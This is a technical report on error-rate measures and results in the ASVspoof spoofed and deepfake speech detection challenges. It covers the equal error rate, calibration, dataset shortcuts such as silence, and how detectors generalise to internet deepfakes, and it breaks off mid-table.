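# Error rates of spoofed and deepfake speech detection in the ASVspoof challenges

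## What the equal error rate measures

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in which research teams build software to distinguish recordings of real people from speech that a machine has generated, converted or played back. There have been five rounds, in 2015, 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2024. Researchers most often quote the equal error rate (EER) from these rounds, a percentage for which lower is better. The best systems now score well under 1% on some of the test sets.

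The "ASV" in ASVspoof stands for automatic speaker verification, software that checks from a voice whether speakers are who they claim to be, as when a bank's phone line accepts a caller's voice in place of a password. An attacker can try to fool such a system with text-to-speech software, which turns written text into speech, now often in a voice copied from a few seconds of audio. Voice conversion makes one person's recorded speech sound like another person's. The crudest method is a replay attack, in which the attacker plays a recording of the target to the microphone. All of these count as spoofed speech. Bona fide speech is a recording of a real person speaking, without synthesis, conversion or replay. "Deepfake" usually means speech that a neural network produced to pass as a real person's, whether to a machine or a human listener.

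Speaker verification was very vulnerable to spoofing. King (2025), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, attributes this to early statistical models for generating speech, which happened to closely resemble those for verifying speakers, so even poor synthetic speech was accepted. In *ASVspoof 2015*, Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues (2015) report that their verification system had an error rate of 0.42% with no attack. The rate averaged 29.30% across ten kinds of spoofed speech and reached 45.79%, close to guessing, against one open-source text-to-speech program.

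Before the challenge, each research group tested its detector on its own data, with its own rules and its own measure, and Wu and colleagues judged comparisons between the results to be close to meaningless. Most groups also trained their detectors on examples of the exact attack used in the test, which no bank can do. The challenge was meant to fix both problems with a common dataset, a common score and some attacks that appear only in the test.

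### From scores to an error rate

A detector (ASVspoof papers say "countermeasure") takes in a recording and puts out one number. A higher score means that the recording is more likely bona fide. The score decides nothing until someone picks a threshold, accepts the recordings above it and rejects the rest. For a threshold θ there are then two ways to be wrong:

- false rejection rate, FRR(θ) = bona fide recordings scoring θ or less ÷ all bona fide recordings
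- false acceptance rate, FAR(θ) = spoofed recordings scoring above θ ÷ all spoofed recordings

Raising the threshold rejects more speech, both genuine and spoofed, so the false rejection rate rises and the false acceptance rate falls. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal.

In ASVspoof papers, a "miss" is a rejected real recording and a "false alarm" is an accepted fake. Readers who think of the detector as an alarm for fakes would expect the reverse. The convention comes from speaker recognition contests, where the task is to find the genuine speaker. In this report, "false rejection" always means real speech that the detector classifies as spoofed, and "false acceptance" always means spoofed speech that it accepts as real.

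At the threshold where its false rejection and false acceptance rates are equal, a detector with an EER of 5% rejects 50 of 1,000 bona fide clips and accepts 50 of 1,000 spoofed ones.

If the same detector, at the same threshold, screens 10,000 phone calls of which 1% are fake, it catches 95 of the 100 fakes. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 real calls, which is 495 calls. Only 95 of the 590 flagged calls, or about 16%, are fake. This differs from the previous example only because the proportion of fakes has changed. King regards some false rejection of genuine speech as a fundamental difficulty for every detector. When fakes are rare, these false rejections far outnumber the fakes caught.

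On the phone line, the detector makes 500 errors in 10,000 calls, while accepting every call without it would produce only 100, because the crossing threshold is a bad choice for that phone line. Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021) showed in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* that if the scores are perfectly calibrated and the user knows the true share *P* of one class, a well-chosen threshold keeps the overall error rate at or below the smallest of *P*, 1 − *P* and the EER. For the phone line, that limit is 1%. Their result also means that the EER is the error rate of an ideally run detector under the least favourable mix of real and fake speech.

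The 2021 round had three tasks: logical access (generated speech fed directly into a phone or voice-login system), physical access (replayed speech) and deepfake (generated speech in compressed media). In *ASVspoof 2021*, Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues (2021) chose the equal error rate for the deepfake task because it needs no assumptions about how common fakes are or how serious each kind of error is, and because it is an upper bound on the lowest achievable error rate.

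This bound holds only if the detector is calibrated. *QBFF* (2026), a paper on a new detector, explains that among recordings to which a calibrated system assigns a 90% probability of being bona fide, about 90% should be. More loosely, calibration is how well a detector's scores support a threshold chosen before anyone sees the test data. Brümmer and colleagues describe a speaker verifier with an EER of about 0.1% on very clean speech. Its actual error rate was far higher because the clean recordings had shifted the scores.

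An EER of 50% is chance performance. If the scores carry no information, a threshold that accepts 30% of the fakes also accepts 30% of the real speech, and so rejects 70% of the real speech. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so they can be equal only at 50%. An EER above 50% means that the scores tend to rank fakes as more genuine than real speech. Reversing the sign of every score would turn an EER of 60% into one of 40%.

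### A threshold chosen with the labels in hand

An evaluator needs to know which test recordings are fake to find the threshold where the two error rates are equal. An operator does not know which recordings are fake, so the EER describes a threshold that the operator could not have set in advance.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, measured the effect of setting a detector's threshold on one dataset and applying it to another. They tested SSL-AASIST, a widely used public detector that adapts a large speech model pre-trained on unlabelled audio. Its developers had trained it on the 2019 logical access data. Without changing its weights, Zhou and Wang ran it on 31,662 test clips from the same 2019 task, found an EER of 0.21%, and fixed the threshold at the value that gave this rate. They then applied that threshold to In-the-Wild, a set of 31,779 real and fake clips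 of public figures from the internet.

The EER on In-the-Wild was 11.2%, which is worse but perhaps usable. At the threshold carried over from 2019, the detector rejected 78.7% of the real speech, or roughly 15,700 of 19,963 clips, and accepted 0.3% of the fakes. The average of the two rates was 39.5%. The detector could still rank real speech above fake fairly well, but the scores for real speech had dropped as a group, and most were now below the threshold. On a sample from the 2021 deepfake task, the same procedure gave an EER of 7.9% and an average error of 17.1%, with 33.9% of real speech rejected.

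Zhou and Wang tested seven corrections that an operator could make using only unlabelled recordings from the new source. They also proved that any correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves the EER unchanged, because a threshold can still split the recordings in all the same ways. Several popular corrections preserve the order, so the EER does not measure whether they help or do harm.

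| Correction, tested on In-the-Wild | EER | Average error | Real speech rejected | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.18% | 39.49% | 78.7% | 0.3% |
| Standardise scores by their mean and spread | 11.18% | 45.02% | 89.9% | 0.1% |
| Rescale and shift scores, using guessed labels | 11.18% | 24.39% | 47.3% | 1.5% |
| Align the average of the network's internal features with the 2019 data | 11.18% | 46.65% | 93.2% | 0.1% |
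| Align how those features vary together as well | 11.09% | 43.69% | 87.2% | 0.2% |
| Normalise each score against similar In-the-Wild clips | 60.16% | 60.70% | 77.5% | 43.9% |
| Normalise each score against similar real clips from 2019 | 12.11% | 38.63% | 76.1% | 1.2% |
| Re-estimate the network's internal normalisation statistics | 11.23% | 39.26% | 78.3% | 0.3% |

The best of these corrections cut the average error to 24.4% but still rejected nearly half of all real speakers. It treats the top quarter of scores as real and the bottom quarter as fake, then places the threshold between them. In the 2021 deepfake sample, 96% of the clips are fake, so both quarters consist mostly of fakes. The correction accepted every clip in that sample, for an average error of 50%. Normalising against similar In-the-Wild clips is borrowed from speaker verification, where the comparison set contains only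 impostors. Here the set contained both real and fake clips, so fakes were mostly compared with other fakes, and the ranking was worse than chance.

This result comes from one detector and one way of setting the threshold, and the test used only subsets of the 2019 and 2021 sets. An operator with labelled recordings from its own traffic could also move the threshold and close much of the gap between 39.5% and 11.2%. Still, Zhou and Wang's recommendation to publish the error rates at a carried-over threshold next to the EER seems right and takes little extra work.

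A threshold set at the EER on one dataset can also miss most of the fakes in another. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, set a threshold for each of 11 public detectors at its EER on six pooled benchmarks, then ran the detectors on synthetic speech in 66 languages. Nes2Net rejected 99.8% of the Chechen fakes but only 0.01% of the Catalan ones. The version of SSL-AASIST in this test rejected only about 11% of the English fakes. The corpus contains no real speech, so the test cannot measure false rejections, and a high rejection rate may mean little. AASIST3 rejected 93% of the English fakes, but its EER on the pooled benchmarks was 41%, so at the same threshold it also rejected 41% of the real speech in those benchmarks.

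### Why the 2024 round changed its main score

The organisers came to much the same view of the EER. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, their full evaluation of the 2024 round, give two facts about real use that the EER ignores: someone must set the threshold in advance, and the two errors are not equally serious. For the 2024 round they moved to a detection cost function (DCF), which adds up the two error rates with a weight on one of them:

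DCF(θ) = β × FRR(θ) + FAR(θ)

The organisers' earlier summary, *ASVspoof 5* (2024), states the assumptions behind the weight β. Rejecting a real recording has a cost of 1, accepting a fake has a cost of 10, and 5% of recordings are fake. The expected cost per recording is then 1 × 0.95 × FRR + 10 × 0.05 × FAR, or 0.95 × FRR + 0.50 × FAR. Dividing by 0.50 gives false rejections a weight of 1.90. They get the larger weight despite their lower cost because real recordings are assumed to be 19 times as common as fakes, which outweighs the tenfold difference in cost.

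The round's main score, minDCF, is the lowest value of this cost that any threshold gives on the test data. A system that accepts everything scores 1.0, because it rejects no real speech and lets in every fake, so a useful detector must score lower.

minDCF weights the errors, but its threshold is still chosen using the true labels. The organisers therefore also reported the same cost at a preset threshold, −log β, or about −0.64. This threshold is right if each score is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the evidence is if the recording is real than if it is fake. At −0.64, the detector rejects a recording only when the evidence is at least 1.9 times as probable if the recording is fake as if it is real.

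Two entries from the open condition, where teams could use models pre-trained on outside data, show how far the two costs can diverge. The organisers identify the teams only by codes.

| Entry | minDCF | Cost at the preset threshold |
|---|---|---|
| T45 (winner) | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| T27 (third) | 0.094 | 0.138 |

At the preset threshold, the winning detector, T45, had a cost of 1.0000, the same as using no detector. In total, 14 of the 34 open-condition entries had this cost, including three of the top four. Switching from the EER to minDCF, however, made almost no difference for T45. Its EER was 2.59%, and its cost at the EER threshold would be 2.90 × 0.0259, or 0.075, the same as its minDCF to three decimals.

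T45 failed because its scores ran from 0 to 1, like probabilities. They were all above the threshold of −0.64, so it accepted every recording, real or fake. T27 had passed its scores through a standard calibration step first.

Wang and colleagues answer that poor calibration is easy to fix. They converted T45's scores *y* from probabilities to log-odds with the formula log(*y*/(1 − *y*)), which greatly improved results over the range of thresholds they examined, without retraining. They add that ranking teams only on the cost at a preset threshold could place a good detector low just because its threshold is badly set, whereas building a detector that separates the classes better takes a lot of time and resources. The challenge had encouraged calibrated scores but not required them, and minDCF, like the EER, is unaffected by any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order.

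This is a fair defence for T45 but not for the In-the-Wild result, where the units of the scores were not the problem. Applying the log-odds formula, or any other fixed order-preserving formula, to both the 2019 and In-the-Wild scores moves the threshold in the same way, so the detector still rejects 78.7% of real speech. Correcting this requires information about the new recordings, and the seven attempts to extract it without labels produced no method that reduced the average error on both test sets. Wang and colleagues say that future rounds may adopt a calibration-sensitive measure as the main score.

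## Error rates in the five ASVspoof rounds, 2015 to 2024

The best ASVspoof entry for detecting replayed speech had an EER of 0.39% in 2019 and 24.25% in 2021. The rate rose because the organisers switched from simulated replays to recordings made in real rooms, while the teams had only simulated replays to train on. Every round changed the attacks, the real speech or the training rules, so comparing the best scores across rounds requires accounting for these changes.

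The table compares the lowest EER in each task with that of the organisers' best baseline, a ready-made detector that teams try to beat. Except for 2017, the figures come from the organisers' own papers: Wu and colleagues for 2015; Todisco, Wang and colleagues (2019), *ASVspoof 2019*, for 2019; Yamagishi and colleagues for 2021; and Wang and colleagues for 2024. The 2017 best of about 6.7% is commonly quoted but less firmly sourced than the rest, and the table omits the 2017 baseline for the same reason.

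| Round and task | Spoofed speech in the test | Source of the real speech | Training data allowed | Baseline EER | Best EER | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | TTS and voice conversion, 10 methods | VCTK | Challenge data only | none | 1.21% | EER, averaged over attacks |
| 2017 | Replay | RedDots | Challenge data only | – | about 6.7% | EER |
| 2019 logical access | TTS and voice conversion, 13 methods | VCTK | Challenge data only | 8.09% | 0.22% | t-DCF |
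| 2019 physical access | Simulated replay | VCTK | Challenge data only | 11.04% | 0.39% | t-DCF |
| 2021 logical access | The 13 methods of 2019, mostly sent over phone systems | VCTK | 2019 data only | 9.26% | 1.32% | t-DCF |
| 2021 physical access | Replay in real rooms | VCTK, played through a loudspeaker | 2019 simulated data only | 38.07% | 24.25% | t-DCF |
| 2021 deepfake | Over 100 methods, mostly compressed | VCTK and two voice conversion contests | 2019 data only | 22.38% | 15.64% | EER |
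| 2024 closed condition | TTS, voice conversion and adversarial attacks, 16 in all | Audiobook readings | Challenge data only | 29.12% | 8.61% | minDCF |
| 2024 open condition | Same as closed | Same as closed | Outside data and pre-trained models too | none | 2.59% | minDCF |

VCTK is a collection of recordings of about 100 people reading English sentences in a studio-quality room. RedDots is a collection of recordings made for speaker recognition research. The tandem detection cost function (t-DCF) measures the errors of a detector and a speaker verification system working together, so accepting a fake raises the t-DCF more if that kind of fake tends to fool the verifier.

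### What each round changed

The 2015 test contained fakes from ten methods, five of which were also in the training data. The winner among 16 teams had an EER of 0.41% on the five familiar methods and 2.01% on the five new ones. Another team got 0.003% on the familiar methods but 5.23% on the new ones. Wu and colleagues saw a risk that detectors would overfit to the attacks they had trained on. Later tests included fewer familiar attacks, with two of 13 in the 2019 logical access task and none of 16 in 2024.

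The 2017 round dropped synthetic speech and tested only replayed recordings. In 2019 the organisers tested both kinds of attack as separate tasks and added neural speech generators. According to Todisco and colleagues, the best of these generators produced speech that people could not tell from real speech.

The winning EER of 0.22% in 2019, from a combination of seven neural networks, is an outlier. The runner-up scored 1.86%, and very few of the 48 teams got below 5%. Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in *ASVspoof 2019*, their longer analysis of the round, that the lowest EER among the five leading single-model entries was 4.04%.

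The organisers issued no new training data for 2021, so teams trained on the clean 2019 recordings. Their detectors were tested on speech that had passed through internet and landline phone systems or been compressed in formats such as MP3. The phone systems raised error rates only modestly, and the best logical access EER was 1.32%. Error rates were much higher in the deepfake task, for reasons that had little to do with compression.

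The 2024 round replaced the studio speech with audiobook recordings by almost 2,000 people, each using their own room and microphone. The people who made the fakes could also test them against stand-in detectors and adjust them before submitting them. Seven of the 16 attacks added adversarial filters, which alter the audio to mislead a detector, a speaker verifier or both. AASIST, a detector that had done well on earlier rounds, had an EER of 29.12% in this round.

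The open condition, also new, let teams use outside recordings and self-supervised speech models, which are pre-trained on unlabelled speech. One team entered both conditions without such a model and got an EER of 9.18% in each, ranking second in the closed condition and 26th in the open one.

### Replayed speech

Nautsch and colleagues attribute the sharp improvement in replay scores between 2017 and 2019 mostly to the data. The 2017 recordings contained background noise and channel distortion that came from the original speech collection rather than from replaying, and the 2019 recordings had neither.

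The 2019 replays were also simulated. Software calculated how speech would sound in 27 combinations of room size, echo and distance from the microphone, and how nine kinds of replay would change it. To test whether systems that detected simulated replays could also detect real ones, the organisers hid 540 bona fide recordings and 2,160 real replays in the test set and left them out of the ranking. They made these recordings with 26 speakers in three rooms.

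| 2019 physical access entry | EER, simulated replay | EER, real replay |
|---|---|---|
| Winner (three models combined) | 0.39% | 30.74% |
| Winner's single model | 0.52% | 19.68% |
| Second place | 0.54% | 20.02% |
| Third place | 0.59% | 33.66% |
| Best baseline | 11.04% | 12.73% |

The baseline, which had finished 33rd on simulated replays, beat all five leading teams on real ones. Adding two more models to the winner's best model lowered its error slightly on simulated replays but raised it by 11 percentage points on real ones. Nautsch and colleagues think background noise is the likely cause, since the simulated and real results were closer for recordings from quieter rooms.

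In 2021 the organisers made real replay the main test, with nine rooms, three microphones and six talker positions. For the genuine speech, they played 670 VCTK recordings through a high-quality loudspeaker instead of using live talkers, so a detector had to separate speech played once from speech played, recorded and played again. Nearly half of the entries beat the best baseline, but the winner had an EER of 24.25%. Detection was hardest when the attacker had good equipment and recorded close to the talker.

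This time the hidden subset contained simulations, which the organisers built from acoustic measurements of the same rooms and devices. Most of the ten leading detectors did worse on them than on the real recordings. Four had a t-DCF above 0.99, where 1 means the detector adds nothing. One of the top five did better on the simulations, with a t-DCF of 0.656 against 0.722 on the real recordings. Training with simulated room echoes seems to have helped. Yamagishi and colleagues suspect the simulation lost traces that real rooms and devices leave in a recording. They warn against using simulated tests to estimate performance in real rooms.

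The 2024 round had no replay task, so 24.25% is still the latest ASVspoof result for replay. In their 2023 review of the 2021 round, Yamagishi and colleagues found that few studies had used its replay data.

### Silence as a clue

Detectors can also score well by relying on patterns specific to the dataset. VCTK recordings have long silences before and after the speech. Voice conversion starts from a recording and keeps its silences, but the text-to-speech systems in the 2019 data produced clips with shorter ones. A detector trained on these data can therefore learn that a clip with a long silence at the start is probably real. That cue works on the dataset but fails if an attacker adds silence to a fake clip.

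The organisers tested this in 2021 with hidden subsets from which software had cut the silences. The EERs of the leading logical access and deepfake entries, all below 10% on comparable clips with the silences left in, rose to more than 20%. Text-to-speech became much harder to detect, and voice conversion less so. Four baselines showed which silences mattered. RawNet2, a neural network that works directly on the waveform, had these EERs on the logical access data:

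| Silence removed | RawNet2 EER |
|---|---|
| None | 9.50% |
| Between words only | 7.80% |
| At the start and end only | 35.00% |
| All | 37.97% |

Removing the pauses between words did no harm. Cutting the two ends took the detector most of the way to chance.

Replay detectors also got worse without silence, though less so. Replaying a clip does not change its length, so these detectors cannot have relied on the length of the pauses. Room noise in the pauses may be legitimate evidence, as Yamagishi and colleagues point out, but an attacker can easily remove it.

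For 2024 the organisers removed the silences at the start and end of every test clip. RawNet2, again a baseline, had an EER of 36.04%, close to its 35.00% on the trimmed 2021 clips. The speech, the attacks and the training data had also changed, so the match may be a coincidence. But it suggests that some of the jump in baseline error between 2021 and 2024 came from removing the silences, which had been an unintended clue to whether a clip was spoofed.

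### Where the real speech came from

In the 2021 deepfake task, teams could check their progress on a small sample before the final test. The winner had an EER of 0.24% on the sample and 15.64% on the final test. Another team's EER rose from 0.10% to 23.57%. The final test had new compression settings and many new fakes. It also had real speech from two sources absent from the sample, the 2018 and 2020 Voice Conversion Challenges, in which teams built voice conversion software.

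Yamagishi and colleagues recalculated the EERs using only real and fake clips from particular sources. They also tried a detector that scores each clip solely by its proportion of silence.

| Real clips from | Fake clips from | Winner | Best baseline | Silence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | All sources | 15.63% | 22.38% | 37.59% |
| 2018 contest | All sources | 23.39% | 34.44% | 44.17% |
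| 2020 contest | All sources | 16.98% | 31.48% | 51.14% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | All sources | 0.55% | 3.56% | 10.36% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2019 | 0.33% | 6.21% | 24.98% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | Both contests | 0.60% | 3.09% | 9.19% |

When the test includes real speech from the 2019 source only, the winner's EER falls from 15.63% to 0.55%, even though every fake is still included. Detectors correctly gave low scores to the unfamiliar fakes, but the main problem was that they also gave low scores to the unfamiliar real speakers.

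The last column points to part of the reason. When the real clips come from the 2019 source, the proportion of silence alone gives an EER of about 10%, less than half the best baseline's EER on the full test. The same measure separates real 2019 clips from real 2018 contest clips with an EER of 11.90%, although neither set contains fakes. The silence scores cover only uncompressed clips, so the columns are not strictly comparable. The scores also do not prove that the submitted detectors relied on silence. Yamagishi and colleagues say only that it would not be surprising if they had, at least in part.

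### Whether the rounds form a trend

The best EERs cannot be compared across rounds to measure progress. Even the 2015 and 2019 figures, which both concern clean VCTK speech, were calculated differently. The 1.21% for 2015 is the average of ten EERs, each with its own ideal threshold for one attack, while the 0.22% for 2019 comes from a single threshold for all attacks. Nautsch and colleagues compared the top ten entries from each round and found similar error rates in 2015 and 2019, even though the generators had improved. They took this as a sign that detection had kept pace, but advised caution because the attacks and the division of the data had changed and the 2019 teams may have been optimising for t-DCF.

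The baselines allow a rougher check because the organisers used three designs in more than one round. Two are older statistical models, one using CQCC features to describe the sound spectrum and the other using LFCC features, and the third is RawNet2.

| Baseline | 2019 logical access | 2021 logical access | 2021 deepfake | 2024 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model, CQCC | 9.57% | 15.62% | 25.56% | – |
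| Statistical model, LFCC | 8.09% | 19.30% | 25.25% | – |
| RawNet2 | – | 9.50% | 22.38% | 36.04% |

The tests kept getting harder for these designs. But the best entries' EER rose to 15.64% in the 2021 deepfake task and then fell to 8.61% in the 2024 closed condition, where RawNet2 did worse than in any earlier round. Teams had clearly become better at building detectors for the data they were given. The size of that improvement can't be measured from these numbers, because RawNet2 also had new training data in 2024.

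Error rates on a round's test set also keep falling after the round ends. The 2021 deepfake test produced an EER of 15.64% in that year's ranking. Yamagishi and colleagues list three detectors built on self-supervised speech models that reached 6.18%, 4.98% and 2.85% on it within about a year of the challenge. Wang and colleagues have since reported 1.80% for a detector of this kind whose training data included the 2024 set. The 2021 rules barred outside speech data, so none of these detectors would have been allowed, and researchers working after a round also know what went wrong in it. A quoted EER therefore means little without the detector's date and training data.

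The most direct test of comparability came after the 2024 round, when Wang and colleagues asked the builders of the top five open-condition entries to run the same detectors on data from earlier rounds. All but the winner agreed. Each test set had 3,000 real and 3,000 fake clips. The organisers added clips from In-the-Wild, the collection of public figures' voices from the internet.

| 2024 open-condition entry | 2024 data | 2015 data | 2019 logical access | 2021 logical access | 2021 deepfake | In-the-Wild |
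|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second place | 3.37% | 10.8% | 16.27% | 15.73% | 11.57% | 14.71% |
| Third place | 3.30% | 10.4% | 17.33% | 18.7% | 10.63% | 13.37% |
| Fourth place | 4.23% | 12.3% | 16.73% | 13.13% | 14.87% | 10.2% |
| Fifth place | 4.33% | 10.6% | 26.63% | 25.57% | 14.2% | 6.85% |

The leading systems of 2024 had EERs of 16% to 27% on the 2019 data, where the 2019 winner had scored 0.22% with much smaller networks and no outside speech data. The samples are small compared with the full test sets, but large enough that chance could not explain a gap of this size. The gap suggests that the challenge has not been measuring one general skill, since the 2024 leaders should then have found the older fakes easy. Wang and colleagues conclude that current detectors overfit to particular datasets.

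A newer, less artificial test can be easier than an older one. All four detectors had lower error rates on In-the-Wild than on the 2019 studio recordings. The detector with the lowest In-the-Wild error, 6.85%, had the highest error on the 2019 data.

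## Why error rates rose on the In-the-Wild dataset

In-the-Wild dates from 2022, when nearly all published tests of fake speech detectors used ASVspoof data. Müller, Czempin and colleagues built it to test how such detectors perform on fakes from the internet, and described it in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022). It contains 37.9 hours of speech from 58 English-speaking celebrities and politicians. The 17.2 hours of fake speech come from 219 video and audio files whose publishers openly presented them as deepfakes. For each speaker, the team looked for real recordings, such as podcasts and speeches, with a similar style, emotion and level of background noise. The clips average 4.3 seconds.

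"Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?" rebuilt twelve detector designs and trained them on the ASVspoof 2019 logical access data. Eight of the designs take in a spectrogram, a map of which frequencies are present at each moment, and the paper tested each of them with three kinds of spectrogram. The other four work directly on the waveform. Each version ran on full clips and on four-second clips, for a total of 56 combinations. The paper trained each combination three times and averaged the results.

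| Detector | Input | EER, 2019 test | EER, In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawGAT-ST | Waveform, full clip | 1.2% | 37.2% |
| RawNet2 | Waveform, four seconds | 4.4% | 33.9% |
| MesoInception | Spectrogram, full clip | 10.0% | 37.4% |
| LCNN | Spectrogram, full clip | 6.4% | 65.6% |
| LCNN | Spectrogram, four seconds | 22.3% | 91.1% |

RawNet2 had the lowest error rate on the In-the-Wild dataset, at 33.9%. Müller and colleagues reported that performance deteriorated by up to 1,000%, but this understates their own results, in which RawGAT-ST's error rate grew about thirtyfold.

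About three-quarters of the combinations had an In-the-Wild EER above 50%, which is worse than chance. The LCNN with an EER of 91.1% would have had an EER of 8.9% if its scores had been reversed, lower than its error on the 2019 test. It had learned something that separates real from fake In-the-Wild clips quite well, but that was associated with real speech in the 2019 recordings and with fake speech online.

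The team also retrained RawNet2 with the 2019 evaluation set added to its training data. This exposed the detector to 11 more generation methods and many new speakers, but its In-the-Wild EER was still 33.1%. Müller and colleagues note that all the 2019 data derive from VCTK, the collection of studio recordings, so the extra clips may have added little that was useful for other kinds of recordings.

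### Harder fakes or different data

The 2022 paper ends with two suggestions: that researchers had tailored their detectors too closely to ASVspoof, and that fakes are much harder to detect outside the laboratory. Two years later Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, tested the second. If fakes on In-the-Wild are inherently harder to detect, a detector should struggle with them even after training on In-the-Wild itself. Writing A→B for the EER of a detector trained on A and tested on B, they split the rise in error into two parts:

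(2019→Wild) − (2019→2019) = [(Wild→Wild) − (2019→2019)] + [(2019→Wild) − (Wild→Wild)]

The first bracket is the "hardness" gap, and the second is the "difference" gap. Four detectors were trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the remaining 20%. The results are in percentage points.

| Detector | Total rise | Hardness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 78.2 | −1.5 | 79.7 |
| RawNet2 | 40.6 | −6.4 | 47.0 |
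| wav2vec 2.0 detector | 30.3 | 0.1 | 30.2 |
| Whisper detector | 31.4 | −0.5 | 31.9 |

The last two use large speech models pretrained on other audio. In-the-Wild was not noticeably harder than the 2019 data for any of the four once they had trained on it, and it was easier for RawNet2. The method can detect added hardness. When the team cut the 2019 test clips to a quarter of a second, hardness accounted for 30.4 points of the 33.4-point rise in RawNet2's error rate.

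This is good evidence against the idea that the internet fakes were simply better made. The evidence would be stronger if the team had kept each speaker and source file on one side of the split. They describe only an 80/20 split, and if clips from the same video were on both sides, In-the-Wild would look easier than it is. The experiment also limits how much of the rise can be explained by silence, the accidental clue in the VCTK recordings, because the team trimmed the start and end of every clip and error still rose by 30 to 78 points.

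### Unfamiliar real speech

Müller, Evans and colleagues attribute the difference to unfamiliar attacks. But training on In-the-Wild makes its real recordings familiar too, so their split cannot separate the effect of unfamiliar attacks from that of unfamiliar real speech. Results from other tests point to the real speech as the cause. Unfamiliar real speakers caused most of the winner's errors in the 2021 deepfake task, and almost all the errors Zhou and Wang's detector made on In-the-Wild at its old threshold were rejections of real clips.

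Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *AUDETER*. Their dataset, also called AUDETER, contains 4,682 hours of fake speech from 11 text-to-speech systems and 10 vocoders, which turn a compact description of a sound into a waveform. Every generator worked from the same real recordings, so the team could vary the real speech and the generators separately. They trained two detectors based on XLS-R, a multilingual self-supervised speech model, and tested them on In-the-Wild.

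| Real speech used in training | Generators used in training | EER, AASIST classifier | EER, SLS classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers reading sentences | All | 23.71% | 12.13% |
| Volunteers and US Congress | Text-to-speech only | 11.39% | 11.59% |
| Volunteers and US Congress | Vocoders only | 6.18% | 6.09% |
| Volunteers and US Congress | Five of each kind | 5.52% | 5.18% |
| Volunteers and US Congress | All | 5.05% | 4.17% |

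Leaving out about half the generators raised the error by a percentage point or less, while leaving out the congressional recordings nearly tripled it for one detector and nearly quintupled it for the other. Removing the recordings also removed the fakes made from them, so the detectors had less real and fake speech data, but the difference between the two results is large.

In another test, the same team trained detectors on one text-to-speech system at a time, with the volunteers' recordings as the real speech. On new sentences from the volunteers, average EERs against text-to-speech fakes ranged from 9.7% to 17.8%. On congressional speech, with the same generators, they ranged from 45.5% to 66.9%.

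Pre-training can expose a detector to real speech before it is trained to detect fakes. *A Comparison of SSL-Based Feature Extractors and Back-End Classifiers for Spoofing Detection* (Dao, Matrouf and colleagues, 2026) tested four pre-trained models of the same size, with the same classifier and detection training. In-the-Wild EERs were 15.13% with HuBERT, 9.03% with wav2vec 2.0, 7.82% with WavLM and 2.02% with XLS-R. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 were pre-trained on a collection of English audiobooks, while XLS-R was pre-trained on 436,000 hours of varied speech in many languages. Dao and colleagues attribute XLS-R's lower error rate to that variety. The models also differ in how they learn, but wav2vec 2.0 and XLS-R share a design, so the gap between those two is the strongest evidence here for the effect of training data.

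### Too few kinds of generator

Variety in the fakes also matters, though the EER does not measure all of its effect. Huang, Mao and Qian (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, built training sets from up to eight collections of real speech and, separately, from up to 16 generators. They tested the detectors on ten datasets from other sources. Training on an eighth of the data from each of eight collections worked better than training on all the data from one, so the gain did not come from volume.

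Adding sources of real speech consistently lowered the EER but could reduce accuracy at a fixed threshold. Adding generators strongly improved that accuracy but affected the EER less consistently. Huang and colleagues suggest that varied real speech helps a detector separate real from fake speech, while varied fakes help it label fakes confidently.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on In-the-Wild in *A General Model for Deepfake Speech Detection*. One training set combined the 2019 and 2021 ASVspoof data, with over 100 generators but few real speakers. The other used 2024 data, with many more speakers and fewer generators. The detector was a small classifier on top of a frozen WavLM model, and it labelled a clip fake when its estimated probability that the clip was fake exceeded 0.5.

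| Training data | Accuracy on In-the-Wild | Where most errors fell |
|---|---|---|
| Many generators, few speakers | 0.71 | Real speech |
| Many speakers, fewer generators | 0.75 | Fakes |
| Both combined | 0.80 | – |

None of these accuracies is impressive, since labelling every clip real would score about 0.60 on this test. The detector treated unfamiliar real voices as fake when trained on few real speakers, and let unfamiliar fakes through when trained on fewer generators. The two training sets also differ in age, compression and size, so Pham and colleagues have not isolated either cause. Combining the sets gave the detector more training data as well as a better balance.

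The best evidence that generator variety helps comes from *Exploring the Scale and Diversity of Speech Anti-spoofing Datasets* (Yi, Xue and colleagues, 2026), because it kept the source of the real speech constant. It compared training on a full dataset of about 705,000 clips from 30 generators with training on a mixture of only 63,000 clips from 53 generators. All the real speech in the mixture came from the larger dataset. The mixture lowered the EER from 2.63% to 2.06% on In-the-Wild, from 26.28% to 19.46% on VoiceWukong, and from 23.64% to 17.58% on FSW. The added fakes came from three other datasets, so their new voices and recording conditions may account for some of the gain.

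There is less evidence for the remaining explanation, that years of competition had shaped the designs themselves around ASVspoof. The waveform designs that did best on the 2019 test were also among the best on In-the-Wild. The leading systems of 2024 did badly on the 2019 data. That looks more like detectors overfitting to whichever data they were trained on than designs being tailored to one old benchmark.

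### How far the error has fallen

To measure the effect of training data directly, Wang and colleagues, who organise ASVspoof, trained one detector based on wav2vec 2.0 on every combination of the 2015, 2019 and 2024 training sets. They tested each version on 14 datasets, including Codecfake and DFADD. Codecfake contains fake speech made with neural codecs, which are networks that compress speech into short codes and rebuild it. DFADD contains fake speech from diffusion and flow-matching systems, two newer types of generator.

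| Training data | In-the-Wild | Codecfake | DFADD | Average of 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 12.30% | 36.53% | 20.95% | 20.32% |
| 2019 | 10.68% | 34.10% | 15.92% | 17.04% |
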